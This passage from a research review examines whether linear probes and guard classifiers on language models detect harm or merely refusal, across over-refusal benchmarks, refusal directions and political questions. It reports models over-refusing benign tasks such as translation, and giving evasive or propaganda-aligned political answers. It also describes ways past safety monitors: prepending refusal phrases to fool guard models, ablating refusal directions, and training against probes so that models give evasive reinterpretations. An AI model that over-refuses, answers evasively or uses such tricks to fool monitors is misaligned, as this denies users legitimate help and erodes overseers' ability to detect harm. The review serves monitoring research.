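SS(effect) is the variation in the scores that the factor explains, and SS(error) is the variation that no factor explains. Across nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, the average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. The harmless version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of comparisons. A second direction, computed only from differences between harmful and harmless commands, did no better, with 0.613 for register and 0.006 for content.

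Some of this gap probably comes from the method. The experiment averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence. Turning a command into a statement changes most of the words, whereas changing the topic may replace only one or two, so a change of register could move the average far more. The main direction also came from the openings of replies, so it may differ from one trained on prompts that a model refused. The result is a good reason to include commands, questions and statements in both classes of a training set, but it is weak evidence that probes trained on refusals mostly detect grammar.

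### A similar shortcut in guard models

Guard models, which classify prompts and replies as harmful or harmless, can also learn the wrong cue from the labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". A guard trained on either dataset gets almost no examples of replies that contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

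To test whether guards had learned to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, Feng and colleagues added one to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They used three phrases, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the share of all harmful test replies for which at least one phrase changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless:

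| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe replies, many of which redirect the user or explain a danger instead of simply refusing. Guards trained on this more varied data reacted to refusal phrases hardly more than to the control sentences. The added replies may explain the weaker reaction, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the guards differ in other ways too.

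These guards read replies, while a harmfulness probe reads the model's activations on a prompt, so the probe can't use refusal phrases as a shortcut. But its training data can have a similar gap. If a refusal-labelled set contains almost no alarming prompts that the model answered, a probe can learn that alarming words mean refusal, just as the guards learned that refusal phrases mean safety.

The shortcut can also corrupt refusal labels from WildGuard, such as those Howard and colleagues used. For 51.5% of the harmful replies, at least one of the added phrases changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal. A model that often apologises and then helps would therefore get many false refusal labels, and the probe would learn to flag prompts that lead to apologies.

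### What matched prompts show

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that probes do better than word counts when the wording no longer reveals the label. Zheng and colleagues built pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a verb, and the two kinds were already largely separable in the activations. Tsatsos tested probes on types of XSTest prompt that were not in their training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters.

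The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 and the probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama 3.1 8B, the margin was only 0.03. The probes were therefore using more than simple text features, but how much more depended on the model and the test prompts.

Wu and Wei applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They had Claude write more than 500,000 pairs of requests, matching each harmful request with a harmless one that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks which produces passable stage money. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, and in every family, probes on larger models had lower error. They used the same prompts for every model, so a probe that merely counted words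 should not have improved with model size. But a larger model might also represent subtle phrasing more clearly, so the trend doesn't prove that the probes detected harm.

Two of their other datasets also hold refusal constant. They put the same pairs inside jailbreak prompts or inside data that an AI agent reads, and ended both versions with the same refusal from the assistant. Probe error again fell as models grew. The refusal was identical in both versions, so the probe could not have used its wording to tell them apart.

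Even in these pairs, some words hint at which request is harmful. While Claude was writing the pairs, a program tracked words that appeared too often on one side. After a round of corrections, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 7,377.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, shows how much depends on the training prompts. Schwarz trained classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca and then tested them on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Others were trained on the matched pairs themselves and tested on pairs they had not seen. The AUROCs were:

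| Input | Broad training, broad test | Broad training, matched test | Matched training, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

Activation probes trained on the broad data ranked the matched requests much better than word counts did, but they were poor filters. At the threshold chosen on the broad data, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, because they had learned to recognise dangerous topics. Training on matched requests removed most of the errors, so the activations did contain the information needed to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, but the probes had not learned to use it from the broad data.

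The same probes wrongly flagged no more than 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' probes did. Schwarz chose thresholds differently and took the maximum of each activation coordinate over all the tokens. A probe can evidently have a low false-alarm rate on XSTest and a very high one on other benign prompts.

The text-only results make probes harder to defend. A word-count classifier was nearly useless on the matched pairs after broad training, but had an AUROC of 0.955 after training on other matched pairs. Vocabulary was therefore enough to predict most of the labels, even though the prompts in each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing. Someone who tested only the broadly trained classifier would have concluded that wording could not separate these pairs, and would have overestimated how much information the activations add beyond the wording.

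### The baseline a refusal-labelled probe needs

A probe trained on refusals needs a text-only baseline trained on the same refusals, because a classifier trained on harm labels has learned a different task. In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, a text classifier that predicted harm perfectly would score 96.5% against the refusal labels. A refusal probe with 99% accuracy would seem to gain 2.5 percentage points from the activations. But a text classifier trained on the refusals might also reach 99%, by learning which harmless words lead the model to refuse and which harmful phrasings it complies with.

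The refusals must also come from the probed model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) regressed refusals on the model, the task, the phrasing and the social identity the prompt assigned to the model, and found that the choice of model mattered most. A text classifier trained on another model's refusals would miss words that trigger refusals only in the probed model, so the probe's advantage over the classifier would look larger than it is.

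The baseline text classifier should receive all the text that varies between inputs. If a researcher uses several system prompts, the activations reflect them, so a classifier given only the user's request would have less information than the probe. The probe and the baseline also need the same split of training and test prompts, with matched requests kept on the same side. Tsatsos did this by holding out each type of safe XSTest prompt along with its unsafe counterparts.

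No single text classifier is always the strongest. BERT outperformed logistic regression on the Quora questions, but on Schwarz's matched pairs, a classifier using word counts had an AUROC of 0.955 and one using sentence embeddings from a small language model had 0.908. It is safer to train several and compare the probe with the best.

The number of labels also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a text classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A text classifier has to learn from the labels which words belong together, whereas a probe starts from activations that already reflect what the language model learned in training. If a probe beats a text classifier when both are trained on a few hundred refusals, its lead may therefore shrink as the researcher collects more refusals.

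## Benign requests that are refused, and refusals that are not about harm

Benign prompts that the model refuses can show whether a probe detects harm or refusal, as in the Python example. But most over-refused prompts contain alarming words, so they can't show whether the probe detects refusal or the wording. Testing that requires benign prompts with alarming words that the model answers, and benign prompts with ordinary words that it refuses, such as a request for a text-only model to transcribe a recording.

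| Benign prompt | Harm detector | Refusal detector | Wording detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming words, refused | Passes it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Alarming words, answered | Passes it | Passes it | Flags it |
| Ordinary words, refused | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it |

Each of the three columns fits at least one existing probe. Latent Guard classified 78.5% to 100% of refused benign prompts as harmless. The refusal-trained probe of Miao and colleagues gave such prompts higher scores than nearly all answered ones, and the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged many safe XSTest prompts that the models answer. These probes differed in labels, token positions and training prompts, so their results don't contradict each other.

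### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The question about killing a Python process shows why the safe ones are difficult. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that a version of it contains the phrase "how to kill a python" as well as the word "kill". The request could be about an animal until the last word makes it a question about computing.

Chua and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.9% of these prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 9.1%. Newer models such as Qwen3 8B and Claude Opus 5.5 also refuse few benign requests.

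Low refusal rates on benign prompts are good for users but leave few examples for testing a probe. A rate of 10.9% gives 27 refused benign prompts. If a probe flagged half of them, the standard error of that proportion would be about 10 percentage points. At 3.5%, the rate for Llama 3.1 after HARC training, there would be nine prompts and a standard error of about 17 points. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 synthetic prompts (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, 2026), so a 1% refusal rate would give 800 examples.

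The measured rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three annotators read replies to all 450 XSTest prompts and disagreed about 49 of them. One prompt asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs. The model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. Under the rating instructions in *Refuse without Refusal*, such a reply is a refusal if it withholds the core information and gives only surface-level advice. When a model clearly refuses only a few per cent of safe prompts, the way raters classify replies like this can change its over-refusal rate a lot.

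### Over-refusal depends on the task

Maskey and colleagues studied over-refusal by embedding texts in task prompts. A prompt might ask Llama 3.1 8B to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or to translate a question about making chlorine gas. These texts sound dangerous, but the model only has to classify or translate them. Maskey and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counted both kinds of refusal.

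In the larger of their two datasets, which has twelve tasks, the over-refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37%:

| Task | Benign prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Replying in a conversation | 186 | 9.1% |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 6.5% |
| Tagging parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 0.5% |
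| Decrypting a text | 60 | 0% |

Whether a model refuses therefore depends on the instruction around a text as well as the text itself. *No for Some, Yes for Others* reports a related effect in older models. When the prompt did not require an answer, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%.

A researcher could separate refusal from wording by putting the same alarming sentence into a translation task and a word-shuffling task. A probe that detects refusal should score the translation request higher, since Llama refuses translation requests far more often. The two scores should be about the same if the probe detects alarming words. They might also be similar if the probe responds to the harmfulness of the quoted text instead of the request, which is another way a harm probe can raise false alarms.

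Maskey and colleagues also trained probes at each layer. One separated refused benign prompts from answered ones, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Another separated over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests and was almost perfect from the first layer. The researchers concede that the second probe may have used surface differences, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets. At such an early layer, differences in wording are a more likely explanation than the model already distinguishing mistaken refusals from correct ones.

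### How close over-refusals are to harmful refusals

For the geometry, Maskey and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions at the final token of the prompt:

r = average of refused harmful prompts − average of answered benign prompts

v = average of refused benign prompts − average of answered benign prompts

The first is the harmful-refusal direction, and the second is the over-refusal direction. Their cosine similarity at layer 17 was 0.41, which the researchers interpret as partial overlap.

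The cosine between the two directions is hard to interpret because both start from the same average. If the averages for harmful refusals, over-refusals and answered prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine of its 60-degree angle would be 0.5. A cosine near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that over-refusals are closer to harmful refusals than to answered prompts.

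The harmful-refusal direction is also the direction that filtered labels would produce, since it leaves out the refused benign and answered harmful prompts. So the cosine gives a rough idea of what a probe trained on filtered labels would do with an over-refused prompt. Put the average answered benign prompt at 0 on a line along r and the average refused harmful prompt at 1. The average refused benign prompt is then at

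(|v| / |r|) × cos(v, r)

If the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions were equally long, the average over-refused request would score 0.41, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would classify it as harmless. Maskey and colleagues found that the over-refusal directions for individual tasks were noticeably shorter than the harmful-refusal direction, which would lower the average score further.

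That would make the probe look like a harm detector, but the result depends heavily on the model and the prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes similar comparisons for Gemma 2 9B:

| Model | Refused benign prompts | Cosine with harmful-refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48, from two tasks | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Twelve-task dataset | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Twelve-task dataset | 0.90 |
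| Gemma 2 9B | From a large training pool | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 from XSTest | 0.53 |

With a cosine of 0.90, the probe would flag the average over-refused prompt if v were at least 56% as long as r. With a cosine of 0.10, it would almost certainly not flag that prompt. In Gemma 2, the over-refusal direction from XSTest had a cosine of about 0.15 with the one from the training pool, so over-refusals from one collection may be a poor guide to those from another.

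By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that just before the reply, refused benign prompts resembled refused harmful ones. Task instructions could explain the difference. In the data from Maskey and colleagues, an over-refused translation request shares its opening words with the translation requests that Llama answered. At layer 12, the distance between over-refused and answered prompts in the same task was only about half the distance between tasks. Zhao and colleagues used free-standing questions with no shared instruction.

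Refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals of benign ones share part of their mechanism. When Maskey and colleagues removed the harmful-refusal direction from Llama's activations, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 65% to 20% and over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%. When they instead adjusted the activations separately for each task, over-refusals disappeared and the model still refused 30% of harmful prompts. Over-refusal therefore also depends on something task-specific that the single direction does not capture.

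The task-specific part of this evidence is weak. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from sentiment analysis and translation, and two thirds of those in the larger dataset came from keyword requests. A single direction captured 46.9% of the variation among Llama's over-refusal directions and 79.7% of that among its harmful-refusal directions. For Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 74.6% and 78.9%, so its over-refusals were almost as uniform as its harmful refusals.

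### Refusals with no harm in them

Models also decline requests when they lack an ability or the request leaves out necessary information. These refusals provide the third row of the opening table, since their prompts need not contain alarming words. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares them with safety refusals across 11 sets of prompts. Six cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover missing capabilities, such as requests for unsupported media or questions that treat the model as a person. Two contain incomplete or indeterminate requests, and the last comes from XSTest.

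For each set, the researchers averaged the activations of 32 prompts that call for refusal and subtracted the average of 32 benign prompts. In Gemma 2 9B they took the activations at layer 20, just before the reply. The cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a wide spread:

| Pair of sets | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
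| Crime and unsupported requests | 0.48 |
| General harmful requests and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The lower cosines mostly come from comparing safety refusals with refusals that have little to do with harm. Among the hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, advice and safety concerns sets, the ten cosines average 0.83. Zhao and colleagues found a similar average of 0.89 between refusal directions for different kinds of harm, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

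Some of the numbers also depend on where the prompts came from. All the sets except XSTest use benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so any set from another collection differs from its benign prompts in style as well as content. The safety set from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, has an average cosine of 0.64 with the four non-safety sets, which also come from CoCoNot, while the safety set from WildGuardMix averages only 0.24 with the same four. Both safety sets contain harmful requests, so a shared CoCoNot style may explain much of the difference.

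The researchers' name for the XSTest set, "over-refusal", is misleading. An appendix defines the set's two sides by XSTest's unsafe and safe labels, although the main text describes it as benign prompts that models wrongly refuse. The direction therefore contrasts harmful and harmless requests with similar alarming words. Its cosine was 0.72 with the crime direction and between −0.06 and 0.24 with the four non-safety directions. A harm probe trained on well-matched prompts might not flag most refusals for missing ability or information, even at a token close to the reply.

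The 11 directions looked much more alike when they were used for steering. The researchers added each one to the activations while the model answered 200 test prompts, 50 from each of the four pools. At the highest strength, nearly every direction in Gemma 2 made the model refuse more than 90% of both the harmful and the benign prompts. The researchers describe this shared effect as a single control for refusal.

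But differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower steering strength, the crime and hate speech directions made Gemma refuse all the benign prompts. With the incomplete-request direction, it refused 47% of them, compared with 50% without steering. According to an appendix, the near-identical results reflect the high-strength limit.

The directions also affected the reasons the model gave for refusing. One request was for ways to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, the model replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. A binary refusal label is 1 for both replies, although neither includes an objection to the theft.

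Removing a safety direction stopped Gemma from refusing the prompts about crime and hate speech, but Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety sets. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

### A safety probe tested on unanswerable questions

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, come closest to testing a harm probe on harmless refusals. They wrote 213 groups of four similar prompts. One prompt might ask for a made-up person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for the phone number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, with nearly the same wording but which the model can properly answer.

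They kept a group only if all six models under study refused both problem prompts and answered both controls. For the safety prompts and their controls, dataset labels and refusal labels were therefore identical. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each with extra refusal training. Son and colleagues trained probes on activations at the final prompt token and tested them on both kinds of refusal. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models:

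| Training prompts | Tested on safety refusals and controls | Tested on knowledge refusals and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals and controls | 82–86% | 80–86% |
| Knowledge refusals and controls | 58–63% | 95–96% |

The first row shows a weakness of filtered labels. The safety probes separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones about as well as they separated harmful requests from harmless ones. With equal numbers of refusals and controls, a probe with accuracy A must flag at least a fraction 2A − 1 of the refusals. These probes must therefore have flagged at least 61% to 73% of the unanswerable questions, which would be false positives if the probes were used to detect harm.

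Each prompt had a closely matched control, so wording is a less likely explanation here than in most comparisons. The safety and knowledge directions also had separate controls, which avoids the shared-corner problem, and their cosines were still 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is good evidence that the probes partly detect refusal, but it is not conclusive. The prompts cover sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity abuse, so an unanswerable version could look more suspicious than its control, and a probe that detects harm might respond to that.

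Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on a shared refusal signal, while knowledge refusals rely more on the model's assessment of whether it can answer. A simpler explanation may be that made-up names are easy to recognise, so a probe could reach 95% accuracy just by detecting unfamiliar names. Such a probe would be useless for finding harmful requests.

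The choice of layer may also matter, because the part of the signal specific to knowledge refusals became distinct only in the final layers. There, the safety side of the contrast between safety and knowledge refusals was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". A probe trained on those layers has a better chance of learning to flag only safety refusals, but its training data would have to include knowledge refusals labelled 0.

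### Political refusals

Refusals of political questions are harder to classify because whether the question is harmful depends on whose policy applies. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats political censorship as a type of refusal that suppresses politically sensitive content, often because of outside rules or pressure. If a model refuses a factual question about Tiananmen Square, labeling by refusal puts it in the same class as a request for help with a violent crime.

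Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared a political direction with a safety direction in each of five models. The political direction came from 24 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched controls, and the safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine between the two directions was between −0.14 and 0.07 at every layer tested. In GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 in an early layer, but it was only 0.16 in that layer when the political direction came from a broader set of questions.

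These directions come from dataset labels, so they show how the models represent political topics and harmful requests, not how they refuse them. Yi answered every English political question and had the same near-zero cosines as models that sometimes refused. The result suggests that a probe trained on dataset labels for harm would usually not flag political questions, while a probe trained on refusals would have to learn to flag political content in addition to harm.

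There may be several such reasons for refusal that a probe could learn. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction computed from Tiananmen questions ended nearly all refusals on that topic. A direction computed from eight political topics had a much weaker effect, lowering the refusal rate on a larger set from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Frank also warns about small samples. With eight pairs of safety prompts, the cosine for Yi appeared to be 0.83, but with 120 pairs it was 0.06.

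The label for a political question can depend on the language it is asked in. GLM-4-9B refused none of Frank's English questions but 3 of the 16 Chinese ones. Language may also affect how often a model deflects without openly refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified replies.

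Refusal labels miss much of this behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, answered all 16 of Frank's Chinese questions, but an AI judge gave the answers the highest possible score for following the Party's narrative. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports similar evasions, including omitted information and changes of subject, and used a language model as judge because phrase matching missed them. Using a language model as judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Frank's two human raters agreed perfectly on which replies were refusals but only fairly well on which were evasive (kappa 0.40), and AI judges found two to three times as much evasion as people did.

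### What mixed refusals do to a harm probe

The earlier example with two coordinates, harmfulness and refusal, can also show how refusals without harm would affect a probe. This time, let each coordinate be either 1 or −1. Refused harmful prompts are at (1, 1), answered benign ones at (−1, −1) and harmless refusals at (−1, 1). If harmless refusals make up a share m of the prompts labelled 1, the average of that class is (1 − 2m, 1). Subtracting the average answered benign prompt gives the direction

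(2 − 2m, 2)

The weight on harmfulness is therefore 1 − m times the weight on refusal. With the direction scaled to (1 − m, 1) and the threshold halfway between the two class averages, the scores are

harmless refusal: 1 − (1 − m)²

answered harmful prompt: −m²

A positive score means the probe flags the prompt. With no harmless refusals in the training data, both scores are exactly 0. At m = 0.25 they are +0.44 and −0.06, and at m = 0.5 they are +0.75 and −0.25. A modest share of harmless refusals therefore mainly causes false alarms, and missed harm becomes a serious problem only as the share grows.

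Real refusals don't all share one direction, as the low cosines for incomplete requests show. If a type of harmless refusal has its own direction, a probe with thousands of weights can learn that direction as well and lose little of its ability to detect harm. It would still raise false alarms, because those prompts are labeled harmful in its training data. We don't yet know which of these outcomes is more common, because Son and colleagues trained on each kind of refusal separately, and the studies of refusal directions didn't train harm probes on a mixture.

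The size of m depends on where the prompts come from. A set made from AdvBench and Alpaca should contain few requests that a model can't carry out, while real conversations contain more. CoCoNot covers many reasons for declining a request, and about 60% of its prompts are outside the safety category, although its designers chose that mix.

Removing refusals unrelated to harm afterwards requires deciding why the model refused. von Recum and colleagues sorted 8,650 refusals from public training datasets into 16 categories, grouped into things a model cannot do and things it should not do. Four annotators independently labelled 501 of the refusals, and all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen varied and unusual examples, and some categories are similar, so agreement on whether a refusal was about what the model cannot do or should not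 do may well be higher.

Many replies gave no reason for refusing, and some requests could be refused for two reasons. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model could refuse because of the content or because it can't draw. Vague wording can also hide the harm in a request. Gemma 2 gave a safety refusal when asked how to erase evidence from a crime scene, but it asked for clarification when the request was about getting rid of "the stuff at the place" before someone arrived. Removing every refusal that cites missing information would therefore also remove some harmful requests. It is safer to choose prompts that the model has the ability and information to answer before collecting its refusals.

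## Harmful requests that are answered, and models whose refusals change

When a model answers a harmful request, refusal labels wrongly mark that request as harmless. Latent Guard's accuracy of 55% to 94% on answered harmful prompts suggests that the activations often contain enough information to flag them, but training a probe on refusal labels makes it give that information less weight. The size of this effect depends on how often the model answers harmful requests, which varies widely between models and can change when the model is updated or the requests are reworded.

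### The same requests on eight models

The eight chat models that Zheng and colleagues tested date from 2023, when open models differed more in safety training than they do now. All eight received the same 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests with which each model complied:

| Model | No safety prompt | Meta's standard safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 | 0 |
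| CodeLlama Instruct | 4 | 1 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 65 | 20 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 27 | 0 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 |

These figures need some care, because each model replied to each request 20 times. The table appears to count a request if at least one of the 20 replies complied. If a model complies with a request in a share c of its replies, the chance that the request counts is

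1 − (1 − c)^20

This is already 50% when c is 3.4%. OpenChat may therefore have refused many of its 67 requests most of the time, and labels taken from single replies would mark fewer of them as answered. Llama 2's zero is more reliable because the model complied in none of its 2,000 replies.

Under this way of counting, Llama 2 and OpenChat 3.5 would give different refusal labels to 67 of the 100 requests. Labels from two versions of Mistral, v0.1 and v0.2, would differ on at least 38 requests. The safety prompt alone would change at least 55 of OpenChat's labels.

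The two-coordinate example from the previous section shows what this does to a probe. Harmfulness and refusal are again 1 or −1, but now there are no harmless refusals, and answered harmful prompts make up a share k of the prompts labelled 0. The refused class averages (1, 1) and the answered class averages (2k − 1, −1). The difference between them is proportional to (1 − k, 1), and with the threshold halfway between the averages, an answered harmful prompt scores

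(1 − k)² − 1

With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, CodeLlama's 4% would make k about 0.04 and the score −0.08, close to the threshold. OpenChat's 67% would make k about 0.40 and the score −0.64, so its probe would classify these prompts as benign by a wide margin. The two training sets differ only in the models' replies to the same prompts.

Zheng and colleagues fitted their harmfulness boundary to dataset labels rather than to these replies, and the boundary worked fairly well even in models that complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

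### The same subject in two formats

A refusal label can also change while the model and the subject of the question stay the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 3,668 benchmark questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For some questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused the open-ended version in most of its replies but almost never refused the multiple-choice version. Qwen3 8B showed the same gap, though it refused far fewer open-ended questions.

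Refusal labels collected from the multiple-choice versions would include almost no positive examples, while labels from the open-ended versions would include many. Both sets would correctly record what the model did, but a person labelling the questions by subject would give both versions the same label.

The researchers also computed something close to a refusal-labelled probe, a difference-in-means direction between prompts that each model refused and prompts that it answered. Activations for open-ended questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. Their multiple-choice versions scored about 0.04, almost the same as benign prompts at 0.03, while clearly harmful prompts scored about 0.34. A monitor based on this direction would therefore have classified a hazardous question as benign in the multiple-choice format, which the model answers.

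Picking one of four options gives away less harmful information than an explanation does, which may justify a somewhat lower score for multiple-choice questions. But the multiple-choice scores also did not reflect which questions the model refused in the other format. The result is much weaker for Qwen, which refused few questions and had scores near zero in both formats.

### When a model stops refusing

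Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on training sets of several sizes, and the models began to accept held-out harmful requests. Δ_harm, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token, hardly changed for these requests, even with the largest training set. Latent Guard, which relies on this score, would still have flagged the requests.

If the model began answering a harmful request that it used to refuse, the request's new refusal label would be 0 instead of 1, while its harmfulness score stayed almost the same. A probe retrained on the new labels would learn to classify the request as harmless.

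An appendix complicates this apparently good evidence that harmfulness is a more stable signal than refusal. Zhao and colleagues examined the last template token, where they had argued that models mainly encode refusal. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered. Both groups would have a refusal label of 0, so a signal that recorded only the decision should have been about the same in both. Yet steering with the difference made a model refuse harmless requests at a high rate, much as the original refusal direction did. The effect weakened only slightly as the training set grew.

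The refusal representation also survived, so the experiment can't show that the harm representation is more robust. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mainly changes the style of a model's replies. Alternatively, the last template token may carry a harm signal that made the original model refuse but no longer has that effect in the fine-tuned model. Either way, a vector that causes refusal when added doesn't necessarily predict what the model will do.

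A probe trained on the model's original refusals might therefore continue to flag harmful requests after fine-tuning, whichever of the two tokens it reads. With its weights unchanged, it would then predict refusal poorly but detect harm fairly well. Zhao and colleagues did not train such a probe, and they tested only one narrow kind of fine-tuning. Their main result also covers only harmful requests, and a monitor would need harmless requests to keep their low scores too.

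### Harm signals in models that do not refuse

If a model hardly ever refuses, its refusal labels are nearly all 0. A model that refused 1% of 500 harmful prompts would supply five positive examples, and a probe with thousands of weights could separate those five from everything else by almost any feature they share. Harm labels do not depend on the model's refusals, so several 2026 studies could use them to test whether a probe can still detect harm in such models.

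*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and a modified chat model whose refusal mechanism others had removed. Llorente-Saguer computed a harm direction for each model from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then tested it on held-out prompts from these and three other datasets. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the modified models scored within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models.

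Llorente-Saguer removed the closing punctuation from every prompt because punctuation alone could separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, but other differences in wording may remain. All three harmful datasets were easier to tell from XSTest's safe prompts than from ordinary Alpaca instructions, although the alarming words in XSTest's prompts should make them harder to tell apart. For HarmBench, the average AUROC was 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca. This is probably because many XSTest prompts are questions, while the harmful datasets consist mostly of instructions. The study is therefore convincing evidence that what these directions detect does not depend on the model's refusals, but less convincing evidence that they detect harm.

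*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with a different architecture, Codestral-Mamba-7B, which writes code, has had little safety training and rarely refuses. A linear probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, and 61 of the 64 layers gave more than 0.95. Strengthening the model's refusal direction never produced a refusal. Small increases left the output unchanged, and large ones made it incoherent before any refusal appeared. The model could evidently represent a difference between the two kinds of prompt without having working refusal behavior. But if the prompts differed in vocabulary, that would also explain near-perfect scores at almost every layer.

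Probes can also detect harm in the replies that such models write. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied Mistral Instruct v0.1, which complied with 65 of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier table, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. The probes used activations on reply tokens and annotators' labels from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and replies. Their AUROCs were 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama. These are lower than the scores for prompts, perhaps because every token in a harmful reply was labeled "harmful", including innocuous ones.

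The researchers then trained the models to be safer by penalising activations that the probes flagged. This greatly reduced harmful replies when they kept updating the probes during training, but the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. Instead, the models often produced broken text, gave useless answers or reinterpreted the request. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model described a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

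Labels based on a search for refusal phrases would have missed almost all of this change, because the model used those phrases about as often in response to harmful requests after training as before. A broader definition that counted evasive replies as refusals would catch more of the change, though researchers would still have to decide how to label broken text.

The recipe also shows a limit of harm labels. The researchers fitted a new probe and applied it to another such harmless reply, where the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

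### Following the signals through training

During pretraining, a chat model learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. If the harm signal comes from pretraining and refusal comes from post-training, harm labels and refusal labels should behave differently across model versions.

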